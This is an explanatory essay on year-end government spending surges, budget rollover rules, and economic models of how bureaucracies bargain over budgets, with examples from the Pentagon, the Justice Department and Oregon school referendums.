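Other evidence on quality is older or less systematic. *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* (Fichtner and Michel 2016), a review for the Mercatus Center, describes a 2012 audit in which Missouri's state auditor found that various agencies had spent more than a quarter of their general funds in the last two months of the year, compared with about 17 percent at an even pace. The agencies had paid some bills early and built up stocks that they were slow to use. In a 2007 survey of Defense Department finance and contracting staff, 95 percent thought there was a problem with year-end spending. Yet when GAO reviewed more than 3,200 reports by agency inspectors in 1998, it found only one that linked poor contracting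 to heavy year-end spending.

Robert Behn of Harvard doubted that the surge was inherently wasteful and suggested that it might even be the best pattern for society. The two-period model partly supports him, because holding a reserve is sensible in it.

### The surge outside the United States

A study of one country cannot easily separate the effect of the budget year ending from the effects of other things that happen in the same month. Vera Eichenauer's *December fever in public finance* (2016) compares countries whose budget years end at different times, using 13,209 payments that 27 wealthy donor countries made to World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. The budget year ends in March in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, in June in Australia and New Zealand, in September in the United States, and in December in the other 21. The World Bank recorded the day each payment arrived, so the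 donors' own bookkeeping could not distort the dates.

In the last quarter of its budget year, a donor paid in $86.5 million on average, compared with $60.5 million in an average quarter. That implies an average of about $52 million across the other three. Payments in the first and last months were significantly above an even pace. The weekly figures were too variable to show a significant surge, although payments clearly changed when the year ended. Most of the donors have a December deadline, so separating the effect of the budget year from that of the season depends on data from six countries.

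A donor's finance ministry counts this money as spent when it reaches the World Bank, but the fund can hold it for years before paying for a project. Eichenauer therefore suggests that late payments of this kind may do no less good than early ones. The payments show how strongly a deadline affects the timing of spending, but give little evidence of whether the money is wasted.

Eichenauer also found that the surge was smaller in countries with more effective public administrations. She suggests that better planning, qualified staff and accounting software that shows the remaining balance help agencies avoid leftover funds. She does not claim to have proved cause and effect, since something else, such as a country's political culture, could explain both the better administration and the smaller surge.

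The 2016 study found no conclusive support for either reserves or procrastination as an explanation for the surge. In a later paper with the same title, Eichenauer (2020) reported that donors spent less at year-end when unexpected needs had arisen. Agencies with reserves would behave this way, because those needs would already have used up the reserves. But the result is weaker evidence against procrastination than it looks, since any agency with a fixed budget has less left after an unexpected cost.

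Procrastination may also explain the surge. Eichenauer describes a 2015 study in which the economist Baumann tested a model on monthly spending by government departments in Northern Ireland. In the model, officials dislike effort and put off finding good projects until the end of the financial year approaches. Baumann found that this fitted the data better than the explanation that agencies hold money in reserve. He also criticised the model that Liebman and Mahoney fitted to American spending. To match the surge, it assumes that agencies predict their needs more than ten times less accurately than professional forecasters predict unemployment and similar figures. Eichenauer suggests that agencies may save more than they should, which could produce a large surge without so much uncertainty about their needs.

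The year-end surge is less consistent in total government spending than in contracts. Christl and Köppl-Turyna (2017) report in *December fever rages*, a paper from the think tank Agenda Austria, that the Austrian government pays out about 17 percent more in December than in an average month. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development reports in *Do governments go Christmas shopping* that, in the countries where it works and has data, December spending averages 76 percent above the monthly level for the rest of the year. Some governments pay staff an extra month's salary in December, but wages average less than 15 percent of government spending, so these bonuses could explain only a small part of the rise.

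In Estonia, spending on health care, education and social security barely changes in December, while investment and military spending rise. The EBRD explains that the government delays these items until it is surer of its tax revenue. It holds money back in case income falls short, whereas agencies in the American model do so in case new needs arise. Poland and Finland have no December surge, and the EBRD lists the United States as also having no year-end spike. The American result does not contradict Liebman and Mahoney, because contracts make up only about 15 percent of federal spending and agencies often pay for September contracts months later.

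European contract data fit the American pattern only in part. In *Examining year-end spending spikes in the European Economic Area*, McCue, Prier and Lofaro (2021) used the European Union's register of large public contracts to estimate governments' quarterly spending from 2009 to 2018. They found that more populous countries were more likely to have years in which spending was highest in the fourth quarter. The jump was more common in services and supplies than in building works, whereas construction surges most in the American data. The study is descriptive, so it does not show whether lapsing budgets caused the difference.

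### The Pentagon in September 2025

The surge continued after the years Liebman and Mahoney studied. Fichtner and Michel found that, on average from 2003 to 2015, all but one US executive department did more than a twelfth of its contract spending in September. In fiscal 2015 the State Department did 34.9 percent of its spending in that month, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development did 32.6 percent. Nobody had studied why the State Department's share was so high every year.

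The Pentagon spent $93.4 billion on contracts and grants in September 2025, according to *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners* by Open the Books, an advocacy group that campaigns against government waste. The group counted $50.1 billion in the last five working days and called the month's total the highest for any federal agency since at least 2008. Since 2008, the Pentagon has averaged $62.4 billion in September and $28.9 billion in other months.

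The record sum mostly reflects a larger budget, not an unusually large surge. The Pentagon signed $521 billion in unclassified contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Because September's $93.4 billion includes grants and the $521 billion does not, September's share was at most about 18 percent, compared with 16 percent in the data for 2004 to 2009. The last week's share was at most 9.6 percent, compared with 8.6 percent.

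The late budget could account for the rest. In Liebman and Mahoney's figures for defence, a ten-week delay raised September's share by about 0.9 percentage points. Congress settled funding for fiscal 2025 in mid-March, almost 24 weeks into the year, which at that rate would add about two points. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly told CNN's Khurshudyan, in *Use it or lose it*, that temporary funding had probably restricted the Pentagon for the first half of the year and left it with more to spend in the second.

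Open the Books drew most attention for its list of purchases, which included $6.9 million of lobster tail, $2 million of king crab and a $98,329 piano for the home of the Air Force chief of staff. The food is poor evidence of a year-end rush, because Open the Books' own figures show that the Pentagon bought more than $7.4 million of lobster tail in each of four other months of 2025. Experts told Khurshudyan that the lobster and steak were probably for troops on long deployments before the war in Iran, and that September orders typically also cover holiday meals.

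Furniture spending follows the deadline much more closely. The Pentagon spent $225.6 million on furniture in September 2025, and since 2008 it has spent an average of $257.6 million in September and $38.8 million in other months. McGinn said that agencies usually put off large furniture and technology orders until September and spend their leftover money on them. A large furniture bill in September suggests that an agency buys furniture only if it has money left, but the agency may not be panic buying, because it can plan such an order months ahead.

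These items are also a tiny part of the month's contracts and grants. Furniture, the largest, was about 0.2 percent, so the list cannot show whether the Pentagon spent the other 99 percent well.

### The Pentagon in fiscal 2026

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave the Pentagon a large sum on top of its regular appropriations, for ships, munitions, missile defence and other programmes. Congress passed the law through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon could use the money over several years, but any balance not under contract by 1 October 2026 would face an automatic cut of 8.3 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon races to spend $152B reconciliation pot* (2026).

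By late April 2026 the Pentagon had put only $26 billion under contract. By the end of September it had committed $148.5 billion of $152.4 billion, or 97.5 percent, according to comptroller figures published by ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site. The comptroller presented the rate as a record and a sign of commitment. The Navy and the Air Force each committed 99.2 percent of their shares and the Army 98.1 percent. After consulting Congress, the department had also held back some money for investments in fiscal 2027.

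Sources differ on the total. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) puts it at $156 billion, which would lower the share committed to about 95 percent. Neither account explains the difference. Roll Call estimated from statements by senators and a Senate aide that the Pentagon had committed about $60 billion of the money since late July.

The penalty for waiting was much milder than a lapse. An agency that lets annual money lapse loses all of it, but the Pentagon would have kept about 92 cents of each uncommitted dollar. Waiting made sense for any purchase that would be at least 9 percent better value the next year. If the Pentagon was acting only to avoid the cut, it should have waited whenever a few more months of negotiation would have cut the price by 9 percent.

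The Pentagon may have had other reasons to hurry. Democratic senators had complained in July that more than $75 billion was still unspent. Large weapons contracts also take a long time to prepare, so some begun a year earlier may have been ready by September. Elaine McCusker, a former acting comptroller of the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the slow release of the funds, cuts to the workforce and the late regular budget had strained the system.

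A late budget cannot explain every delay. Congress approved $400 million for American-made weapons for Ukraine almost eight months before the fiscal year ended, but according to Roll Call's Senate sources, the Pentagon committed the last $93 million only in the final week. Supporters of the aid had complained for months that the Pentagon was releasing it too slowly.

It is too early to judge whether the Pentagon spent the reconciliation money badly, because it signed most of the contracts only in the past few months. An official told Breaking Defense that programme offices were struggling to meet the deadline while securing fair prices and adequate oversight. McCusker thought the risk should be small if the money went to programmes that had already settled what they needed.

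## What changes when agencies may keep what they save?

If the deadline causes the year-end rush, an agency that may keep its leftover money should rush less. A 1991 appropriations act gave the US Department of Justice this right, a form of rollover. The department can move unspent balances into its Working Capital Fund, an internal account where money does not lapse.

Under the terms reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), Justice may move a balance until the end of the fifth fiscal year after the one for which Congress appropriated it, when the expired account closes. If the agency in the $100 example belonged to Justice, the department could move the last $7 as late as September 2032. It may spend such money only on equipment for the whole department, computer systems for law enforcement and litigation, and finance and payroll systems. It must notify the appropriations committees of both houses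 before using the money.

Liebman and Mahoney wrote that the Justice Department can roll over up to 4 percent of its annual revenue. But under the law, that limit applies to income a department fund earns by providing services to other offices, and leftover appropriations have no percentage limit. Unspent money from any part of the department can therefore be spent on IT, but an office that saves on its running costs cannot use the savings for next year's running costs.

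Liebman and Mahoney compared the department's IT purchases with its other purchases, and then made the same comparison for the rest of the government.

| Share of spending in the last week, 2004–2009 | Other purchases | IT purchases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agencies | 8.50% | 12.05% | +3.55 points |
| Justice Department | 9.31% | 3.35% | −5.96 points |

Other agencies rush their IT purchases more than the rest of their buying, while Justice rushes its IT purchases much less than the rest. The gap between these differences, 9.5 percentage points, is the estimated effect of rollover. This difference-in-differences method accounts for habits that affect everything Justice buys, since those would also show up in its non-IT purchases.

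Liebman and Mahoney calculated that chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, but they accounted only for chance in the timing of individual contracts. Only the Justice Department had the authority, so anything else unusual about its IT purchasing could produce the same pattern. Their data also begin twelve years after the authority took effect, so they could not compare the department with its own earlier record. However, its other purchases surged at year-end as much as other agencies' did, so good planning in general cannot explain the result.

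The evidence that rollover improves quality is much weaker. On the government's IT Dashboard, projects that other agencies began in the last week of the fiscal year had an average rating of 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for their other projects. Only one of Justice's fifteen projects on the Dashboard began in the last week. It scored 8.3, the highest of the fifteen, while the others averaged 6.7. Liebman and Mahoney urge caution because the result comes from a single project, but they also report a probability of less than one in a hundred that it arose by chance. That figure is too low, because a single project can't show how much its rating might vary by chance. If ratings were unrelated to start dates, a project picked at random would still rank first of fifteen about one time in fifteen.

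### Why Congress has to leave the savings alone

To study rollover in general, Liebman and Mahoney extended their two-period model to an endless series of years, each divided into twelve months. Let A be the budget authority that an agency holds at the start of a month and x the amount it spends. It begins the next month with A − x, except that after the last month of the year it begins with

B + g(A − x)

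where B is the new budget and g is the rule for leftovers. When money lapses, g is zero however much remains. Under full rollover, g equals the whole remainder. Each month the agency weighs the benefit of spending now, αv(x), against the expected benefit of whatever it carries forward.

Suppose Congress wants the agency to start each year with $100, the point at which the benefit of one more dollar equals its cost to society. After a quiet year the agency has $10 left and rolls it over. Congress then votes only $90 to bring it back to $100. The agency has gained nothing by saving and would have done better to spend the $10 on anything even slightly useful. It expects this, so it spends the money. Liebman and Mahoney proved that if Congress cannot bind itself in advance, allowing rollover has no effect because no agency will roll over any money.

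In the extended model, Congress cuts the next budget because the agency already holds part of the money it will need. This differs from the ratchet effect, in which a surplus leads Congress to lower its estimate of the agency's needs. Congress in the model already knows the agency's typical needs, so a surplus shows only that this year's needs were lower than usual. A real legislature knows less, so an agency that saves could lose money for both reasons.

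If Congress can commit to a rule in advance, the best one is to vote the same budget every year, however much the agency has saved. The agency then has no reason to favour a purchase in September over one in October, so the year-end rush disappears. The timing of its spending would then be ideal for Congress, except that the agency could not borrow from next year's budget when needs were high.

Congress might prefer to split the savings, letting the agency keep half and using the rest to reduce the deficit. Liebman and Mahoney show that any such split leaves some waste. If a dollar would buy a dollar's worth of benefit next year, but the agency can keep only 50 cents of each dollar it saves, it will make any purchase now that is worth more than 50 cents on the dollar.

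The Justice Department has faced the commitment problem in practice. In GAO's *Working Capital Fund Adheres to Some Key Operating Principles* (2012), its budget officials said that leftover balances had been unavailable for department-wide priorities in recent years because the department had used them to meet rescissions. In a rescission, Congress cancels budget authority it has already granted. Justice had moved $75 million of leftovers into the fund in fiscal 2010. If its managers came to expect rescissions to take such money, Liebman and Mahoney's model implies that they should have gone back to spending it in September. Liebman and Mahoney's contract data end in 2009, too early to show whether this happened.

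Liebman and Mahoney suggest several ways to make the promise that agencies can keep their savings more believable. Congress deals with the same agencies every year, and if it takes one agency's savings, that agency may never save again and others may stop saving too. Congress could also keep the rolled-over sums out of the standard budget tables, which would make them harder to find. Or it could let agencies keep the money for only a few months. Because Congress usually settles the budget late, agencies would often have spent their savings before it voted.

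### How much better agencies could spend the money

Liebman and Mahoney estimated the gains by calibrating a model, which means choosing its unknown numbers so that its results match real data. The two numbers they chose were how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls and how much an agency's needs vary from month to month. With the right values, simulated agencies spent about 2.2 times as much in September as in an average month, and the quality of their September spending fell as much as the IT ratings did. They then let the simulated agencies roll money over.

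With rollover, an agency could do as much good with $87 as it did with $100 without it. If Congress also chose the best budget under the new rule, it would cut spending by about 15 percent, and the net gain would be 13.3 percent of the agency's previous spending. If the agency could also borrow from future budgets and spent exactly the right amount each month, the gain would be 18.6 percent.

The saving comes from a lower regular budget, which Congress can set because agencies usually start the year with some money already in hand. In principle, Congress can do this and still follow the rule against cutting the budget of an agency that saves, by lowering the budget once, in advance, and then holding it steady whatever the agency saves. But an agency whose budget falls just after it gains the right to save may not distinguish this cut from a penalty for saving.

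Congress could get most of the gain from much smaller changes:

| Change to the rules | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| One-month grace period | 41% |
| Two-month grace period | 66% |
| Four-month grace period | 90% |
| Two-year budgets | 70% |
| Three-year budgets | 90% |
| Full rollover, with a 25% chance that Congress keeps its promise | More than half |

A grace period, which lets an agency spend old money for a few months into the new year, can reduce the year-end rush rather than just move it from September to, say, January. In October the agency also has a new budget that can cover emergencies, so it no longer needs the old money as a reserve and can spend it without hurrying. Even an unreliable promise that agencies may keep their savings helps, because they first give up the purchases that are worth almost nothing. For the same reason, an agency that keeps only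 half its savings should still avoid much of the waste.

A longer grace period gives a larger gain but leaves the savings exposed for longer. With the ten-week delay typical in the 2000s, a two-month grace period would have expired before the vote, while a four-month period would have had several weeks left.

The estimates depend heavily on the two chosen numbers. To reproduce the September surge, Liebman and Mahoney needed very large swings in agencies' needs. In their main version, ideal spending in a month when need is one standard deviation above the middle is about three times that in a month when it is one standard deviation below. Swings that large are plausible for disaster relief but less so for building maintenance, and Baumann also objected to them. If officials rush partly because they put things off, the true gain is smaller, and Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that a deadline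 may then help by forcing officials to act on slow projects. The estimated gain also depends on the formula used for the benefit of spending, rising from 13 to 20.5 percent when they used a different one.

They also assumed that agencies had no unofficial ways of carrying money over. If agencies already do this, legal permission would add less.

### Rollover in Canada, the United Kingdom and Oklahoma

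Governments that allow rollover have reported less dramatic results than the Justice comparison or the calibration suggests. Canada lets departments carry over up to 5 percent of their operating budgets, and has since 1987, according to a study that Fichtner and Michel cite. A Canadian audit published in 1995 found that spending was still unusually high at the end of the year, but that it followed the annual plan rather than last-minute decisions. The minister complained of "March Madness" in 2012, 25 years after the rule began.

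A cap of this kind may partly explain the disappointing results, because a department with more than 5 percent left still faces the old deadline for everything above the limit.

In 1998 the United Kingdom began letting its departments carry unspent money into the next year. Fichtner and Michel report research that found this had little effect on the year-end surge. According to a 2009 study, central government spent about 9.5 percent of its funds in the last month of the year, compared with the 8.3 percent it would have spent at an even pace, so there was not a large surge to remove. That figure covers all spending, so the surge in contracts could have been larger.

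Since 1997, Oklahoma has let state agencies keep unspent money for up to sixteen and a half months. Each June an agency must estimate its surplus and explain how it arose. It must generally spend the money on one-off items, so that it does not come to rely on the surplus for running costs. In a survey of agency officials, 72.5 percent thought the rule reduced wasteful year-end spending, while 17.5 percent complained of costly paperwork and 12.5 percent feared that the legislature would cut their funding if they used the rule. These officials benefit from the arrangement, so their approval is weak evidence that it saves money.

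These cases suggest that a modest rollover rule is unlikely to end the year-end spending rush by itself. They do not disprove the model, because none of them gave agencies both an unlimited right to save and a firm promise not to take back what they saved.

Rollover can also fail to curb year-end spending if an agency's headquarters collects every office's leftovers, because each office still loses whatever it does not spend. Liebman and Mahoney raise this problem, and it fits the Justice Department well. The department can save money, but its offices cannot reserve their own leftovers, and its non-IT purchases still surge in the last week of the fiscal year.

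### When the agency and Congress want different things

The case for rollover depends on the assumption that Congress and the agency value spending in the same way. An agency that shares Congress's priorities will save money only when spending it later would serve those priorities better. Liebman and Mahoney see no reason why disagreements over projects should change the effects of rollover.

An agency that may keep its savings can value its work more highly than Congress does and still time its spending as Congress would wish. Suppose it values all its work twice as highly. It will press for a bigger budget, but it will spread any given budget over time just as Congress would, because doubling every benefit changes none of its choices between this month and the next.

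Disagreement about particular projects is more serious. Suppose an agency has $10 to spare each year and wants a $30 headquarters. Congress would refuse if asked, because it values each dollar spent on the building at 40 cents. It values each dollar of the agency's hurried September purchases at 50 cents. If unspent money lapses, the agency spends $30 on these purchases over three years, which is worth $15 to Congress. If the agency can save the money and its appropriation is broad enough, it builds the headquarters after three years, which is worth $12 to Congress. Rollover leaves Congress worse off and lets the agency avoid asking for approval. Oklahoma's restriction to one-off items would not prevent this, because a building is a one-off item.

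The model also treats Congress as a single body whose values stay the same, but a balance saved over several years comes from the votes of earlier Congresses, whose members may have had different priorities. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had no-year money, kept buying aircraft after Congress had refused it more funds. An agency with a large rollover balance would be in a similar position.

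The International Monetary Fund gave a similar warning in a 2009 guidance note, which Fichtner and Michel summarise. If carry-overs grow too large, budget managers can pursue their own priorities against the government's. The Fund recommended capping carry-overs at 3 to 5 percent of an appropriation even in advanced countries with reliable accounts and audits, and advised most countries with basic budget systems not to allow them at all.

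### Senator Coburn's complaint

Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, made the best-known attack on the Justice Department's arrangement. In a 2008 report that Liebman and Mahoney quote, he objected that the department was rolling over "unneeded and unspent money" every year instead of returning it to taxpayers. According to Fichtner and Michel, he said the department had used its authority to build up more than $2.1 billion while Congress kept increasing its budget. The report's summary sheet, *“Justice Denied” Quick Facts*, lists yearly appropriations of more than $23 billion, so the balance was about 9 percent of a year's funding. The $2.1 billion probably includes money in other accounts, because the department had moved only $1.8 billion into the fund between 1994 and 2006.

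Liebman and Mahoney's model suggests an answer to Coburn. Without rollover, the department would have spent the money on poor purchases in September rather than returned it to taxpayers. But this answer does not cover balances that have already lapsed, which Justice can also move. Its offices had failed to commit that money even with a deadline approaching, and without the special authority the government would have cancelled it after five years. Rolling it over turns a real saving into extra spending, unless Congress lowers the regular budget to match.

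Coburn also had a point that Congress loses some control, since money it voted for one purpose can end up paying for a computer system. The department has to notify the appropriations committees, but that is easier than asking Congress for a new appropriation.

Coburn proposed that the department should keep only half of its unspent money. Liebman and Mahoney show that this kind of split leaves some waste. His 2012 report *Money for Nothing* praised agencies that find efficient ways to work, but said large stockpiles were often "a sign of mismanagement or a lack of need". An agency with a growing balance therefore cannot be sure whether a senator will consider it efficient or conclude that it is mismanaged or has more money than it needs.

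Fichtner and Michel proposed a trial to meet both concerns. Selected offices could roll over up to 5 percent of their contract money into separate accounts, so each would keep its own savings. They adopted Coburn's limit of one half and would make agencies use the money within two years. Halfway through each year, departments would also tell Congress how large a surplus they expected and why. These reports would restore some of the control that Congress gives up, but they are the opposite of Liebman and Mahoney's suggestion to keep the balances out of the standard budget tables. Reporting an expected surplus in the spring would give Congress months to plan a cut.

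## Do agencies seek the largest budget they can get?

Senator Coburn suspected that the Justice Department was receiving more money than it needed. That suspicion fits poorly with the model behind the case for rollover, in which Congress knows an agency's typical needs and sets the budget accordingly. The economist William Niskanen instead assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest budget he can get and that the legislature does not know what the agency's work costs.

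Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what officials might want from their jobs: a good salary, perks, a reputation, power, jobs to hand out, or an agency that is easy to run and to change. He argued that all of these grow with the total budget, so even an official who cares little about pay and mainly wants to improve public services will try to enlarge it. His only evidence was his remark that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their agencies' budgets. He developed the argument in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*.

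### Niskanen's model

The model has one agency and one sponsor, usually a legislature, and only the agency knows the lowest cost at which it could do its work. The agency promises a certain amount of work in return for a single sum, rather than selling it piece by piece, and the sponsor can accept or refuse the offer.

This all-or-nothing offer gives the agency its power. A baker who sells loaves one at a time leaves customers with a gain, because they would have paid more for the first loaf than for the last. An agency that sells a whole year's work for one sum can ask for everything the work is worth to the sponsor. The only limit is that the budget must cover the cost of the promised work.

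Suppose an agency inspects bridges, and the legislature would pay at most 100Q − Q² for Q inspections, in thousands of dollars. The first inspection is worth 99 to the legislature, the second 97, and the value keeps falling because the agency starts with the most worrying bridges. Each inspection costs 60. The legislature would do best with 20 inspections, since the twentieth is worth 61 and the twenty-first only 59. Those 20 are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, a gain of 400.

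The agency offers more than that because it wants the largest budget that still covers its costs. The highest Q at which 100Q − Q² is at least 60Q is 40, so the agency offers 40 inspections and asks for 2,400, which is both their value to the legislature and their cost. An auditor would find no waste, because every dollar goes to inspections. But the last 20 inspections cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, and this loss of 400 cancels the gain of 400 from the first 20.

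Now suppose that drones cut the cost of an inspection to 20. A budget of 100Q − Q² would cover as many as 80 inspections, but the agency stops at 50, where the legislature's total valuation peaks at 2,500. The work costs only 1,000. The other 1,500 is slack, the part of a budget above the lowest cost of the work done.

| Cost of one inspection | Best number for the legislature | Number the agency obtains | Budget | Lowest cost of the work | Slack |
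|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

As costs fall, the agency overproduces less but ends up with money to spare. At a cost of 60 it does twice as much work as it should. At 20 it does only a quarter more than it should, but it needs less than half of its budget. The legislature gets none of the saving, because the budget depends on what the work is worth to the legislature, not on what it costs.

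Niskanen concluded that a new agency, or one whose costs are rising, will look hard for cheaper methods, since each saving lets it obtain a larger budget. Once its budget peaks, the agency has no further reason to economise. He thought this might explain an observation that had puzzled the economist Gordon Tullock, that agencies try to cut costs and also waste huge sums. A body with many products, such as the Defense Department, might do both at once in different programmes.

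An agency with slack gains more by convincing the legislature that its work is valuable than by cutting costs. If the bridge agency persuades the legislature that inspections are worth 120Q − Q², its largest possible budget rises from 2,500 to 3,600 with no change in costs. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their agencies' work, with help from their suppliers.

### Total budget or slack?

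The economist David Friedman thinks that Niskanen chose the wrong goal, and that officials want the most money left over after the work is done, not the largest budget. *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, although his budget is a tenth the size of Abe's.

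The economists Migué and Bélanger had revised the model in a similar way in 1974, borrowing from theories about company managers who value profit that they can spend as they like. In the bridge example, an agency that wants the most slack offers 20 inspections when each costs 60, and asks for 1,600. Twenty is the efficient number, because the gap between value and cost is widest there, but the agency keeps the 400 that the public should have gained. When each inspection costs 20, the agency offers 40, asks for 2,400 and keeps 1,600. At that same cost, an official who cared equally about total budget and slack would offer 45 inspections, a number between those the two models predict.

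On this view, the public gets the right amount of work but pays too much for it. An agency that wants slack also has a reason to cut costs at every level, because it keeps whatever it saves. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) reports that Niskanen himself assumed a more complex set of motives in a 1975 article.

### Officials who prefer a small agency

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubted that senior officials want a large agency. He developed an alternative theory, called bureau-shaping, in the 1980s and in a 1991 book.

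He argued that an agency's policy results from many officials' separate decisions, not one person's wishes, and that a bigger budget benefits all of them whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose a campaign for more money would take an official months of work and bring the agency a hundred new posts. The official might be promoted as a result, but would have the same chance if a colleague ran the campaign. Each official therefore does better to pursue something that brings a personal benefit.

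Dunleavy thought that senior officials, who have the most influence, wanted interesting work in a small, elite office close to ministers. A large department that pays benefits or runs hospitals brings a bigger budget, but also many staff, routine problems and the risk of public failure. Senior officials may therefore be glad to hand such work to contractors or separate agencies. Dunleavy's account fits Britain's Next Steps programme, which moved the delivery of many services out of the policy departments. Under Niskanen's model, we would expect officials to resist that kind of reform because it shrinks what they control.

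Both accounts could be right about different officials. A programme manager may gain a lot from a larger budget that the head of the department would rather not supervise. These are all motives of people with careers, so they are not enough to establish what an AI system running an agency would want.

### How a legislature can bargain

Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's budget-maximizing official but objected to his passive legislature. In Niskanen's model, the legislature shows the agency the most it would pay for each amount of work, then lets the agency choose the amount. Real legislators make the final decision themselves.

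Niskanen answered that committees attract members who value the work of the agencies they oversee. These committees can put a large budget to the full legislature for a yes-or-no vote, and the legislature will accept any budget slightly better than none. Miller and Moe pointed out that the committee, rather than the agency, is then making the all-or-nothing offer. They added that research on Congress had generally found the appropriations committees to be frugal.

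In one model, the committee pays a flat price for each unit of work and decides how many units to buy. The result depends on who has to reveal information first.

Suppose the committee announces how many inspections it would buy at each price, and the agency then picks the price that brings in the most money. If each inspection costs 60, the agency charges 60, because a higher price would bring in less, and the committee buys the efficient 20. If each costs 20, the agency charges 50, and the committee buys 25 instead of the efficient 40. It pays 1,250, of which 750 is slack.

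Now suppose the agency must state how much work it would do at each price before it learns which price the committee will choose. At any price, the agency gets the largest budget by promising as much work as that price will pay for, so its full list of promises shows its true costs. The committee then buys the efficient amount of work, and the agency has no slack.

| Who decides, and how | Inspections, budget and slack at a cost of 60 | Inspections, budget and slack at a cost of 20 |
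|---|---|---|
| Agency wants the largest budget and makes an all-or-nothing offer | 40 for 2,400, slack 0 | 50 for 2,500, slack 1,500 |
| Agency wants the most slack and makes an all-or-nothing offer | 20 for 1,600, slack 400 | 40 for 2,400, slack 1,600 |
| Committee pays a flat price and reveals its demand | 20 for 1,200, slack 0 | 25 for 1,250, slack 750 |
| Committee pays a flat price and hides its demand | 20 for 1,200, slack 0 | 40 for 800, slack 0 |

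The good result in the last row depends on the committee keeping its wishes secret. If an agency with costs of 20 guessed what the committee wanted, it could claim costs of 50 and receive 1,250 instead of 800. Miller and Moe concede that the agency learns something about the committee's wishes from each year's decision, while the committee still learns about costs only from the agency. But a committee's members and priorities change, so what the agency learns goes out of date.

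The flat price also matters, because if the agency can quote a separate total for each amount of work and knows what the committee would pay, it can match its quotes to the committee's valuation, and Niskanen's result holds again. In a case Miller and Moe describe, Congress was choosing an aircraft to support ground troops. Each candidate had a fixed unit price, $4.6 million for the Harrier, and the committee seemed able to order as many or as few as it liked.

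Legislatures can also check what agencies tell them. Political scientists later added such checks to these models and found that even imperfect ones reduce exaggeration, because officials who overstate their costs risk being caught.

Miller and Moe also showed that an agency may get too little money. Suppose the legislature as a whole still values inspections at 100Q − Q², but the legislators with the deciding votes value them at only 75Q − Q² because few of the bridges are in their districts. If each inspection costs 60, the deciding group will accept at most 15, although 20 would be best. Even if the agency wants more, it can't get them unless its supporters trade favours with that group.

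### What happens without a deal

Niskanen assumed that if a legislature turns down the agency's offer, the agency does no work. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked what happens when a rejected offer is replaced by a fallback budget set by law. They had in mind local referendums in the United States, in which a school board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no.

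Suppose again that each inspection costs 60, and that without a deal the legislature would still get 10 inspections for 600. Those 10 are worth 900 to the legislature, so it will reject any offer that leaves it with a gain of less than 300. The agency can now obtain at most 30 inspections, for 1,800. If the fallback were 5 inspections, the agency could obtain 35, and if it were 20, the agency could obtain only 20.

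A lower fallback therefore leads to a higher budget. Romer and Rosenthal proved that this holds whenever the fallback is below the budget wanted by the median voter, the one with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. They also reached a conclusion they called seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if the board can raise some tax without their approval. A board that needs approval for every dollar can threaten to close the schools if voters refuse.

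Economists could test this in Oregon, where a school board had to win a referendum to raise more than a legal limit. That limit was the fallback if the referendum failed. Romer and Rosenthal explain that it was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year. It varied widely between districts, and no current board could influence it. A district that had spent little in 1916 might therefore face a fallback far too small to run its schools. The model implies that its board could win approval for a larger budget than the board of a similar district with a generous limit.

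In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net" that guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Until then, the fallback had often been zero or very low. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares votes held before the change with those held from 1987 to 1990. It finds that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

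This is good evidence about bargaining, because a change in the law altered the fallback while the boards' aims probably stayed much the same. It is weaker evidence about motives. As Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged, a school superintendent may believe that the community needs better schools, and would then request as much money as one who wanted a grander office.

Oregon's boards also did not make a strict all-or-nothing offer, since they could hold a limited number of further votes after a defeat. *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, includes these repeated votes in a statistical model of Oregon districts. A board that is unsure how many of its supporters will turn out does best to start with a high request and lower it after each defeat. Voters who expect this have a reason to reject the first offer, which weakens the board's threat.

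### How well the model has held up

Miller and Moe consider school referendums probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's model, because thousands of voters cannot negotiate with a school board. By contrast, a congressional committee can question officials, rewrite their request and order a different amount of work. The armed services padded their 1994 budget request to allow for expected cuts, which suggests that both sides in Washington bargain. Such padding also means that a large request is poor evidence of a large final budget.

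Niskanen proposed testing his model by comparing public agencies with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies. Miller and Moe cite several such studies from the 1970s, covering fire services, refuse collection, electricity companies and Australia's two airlines, as evidence that public bodies were less efficient. The airline and electricity comparisons do not really test the model, because those companies sell their services at a price rather than receiving a budget for them. Niskanen's account of slack could explain high costs in the other cases, but so could a lack of competition. Cost comparisons also cannot show whether agencies do too much work.

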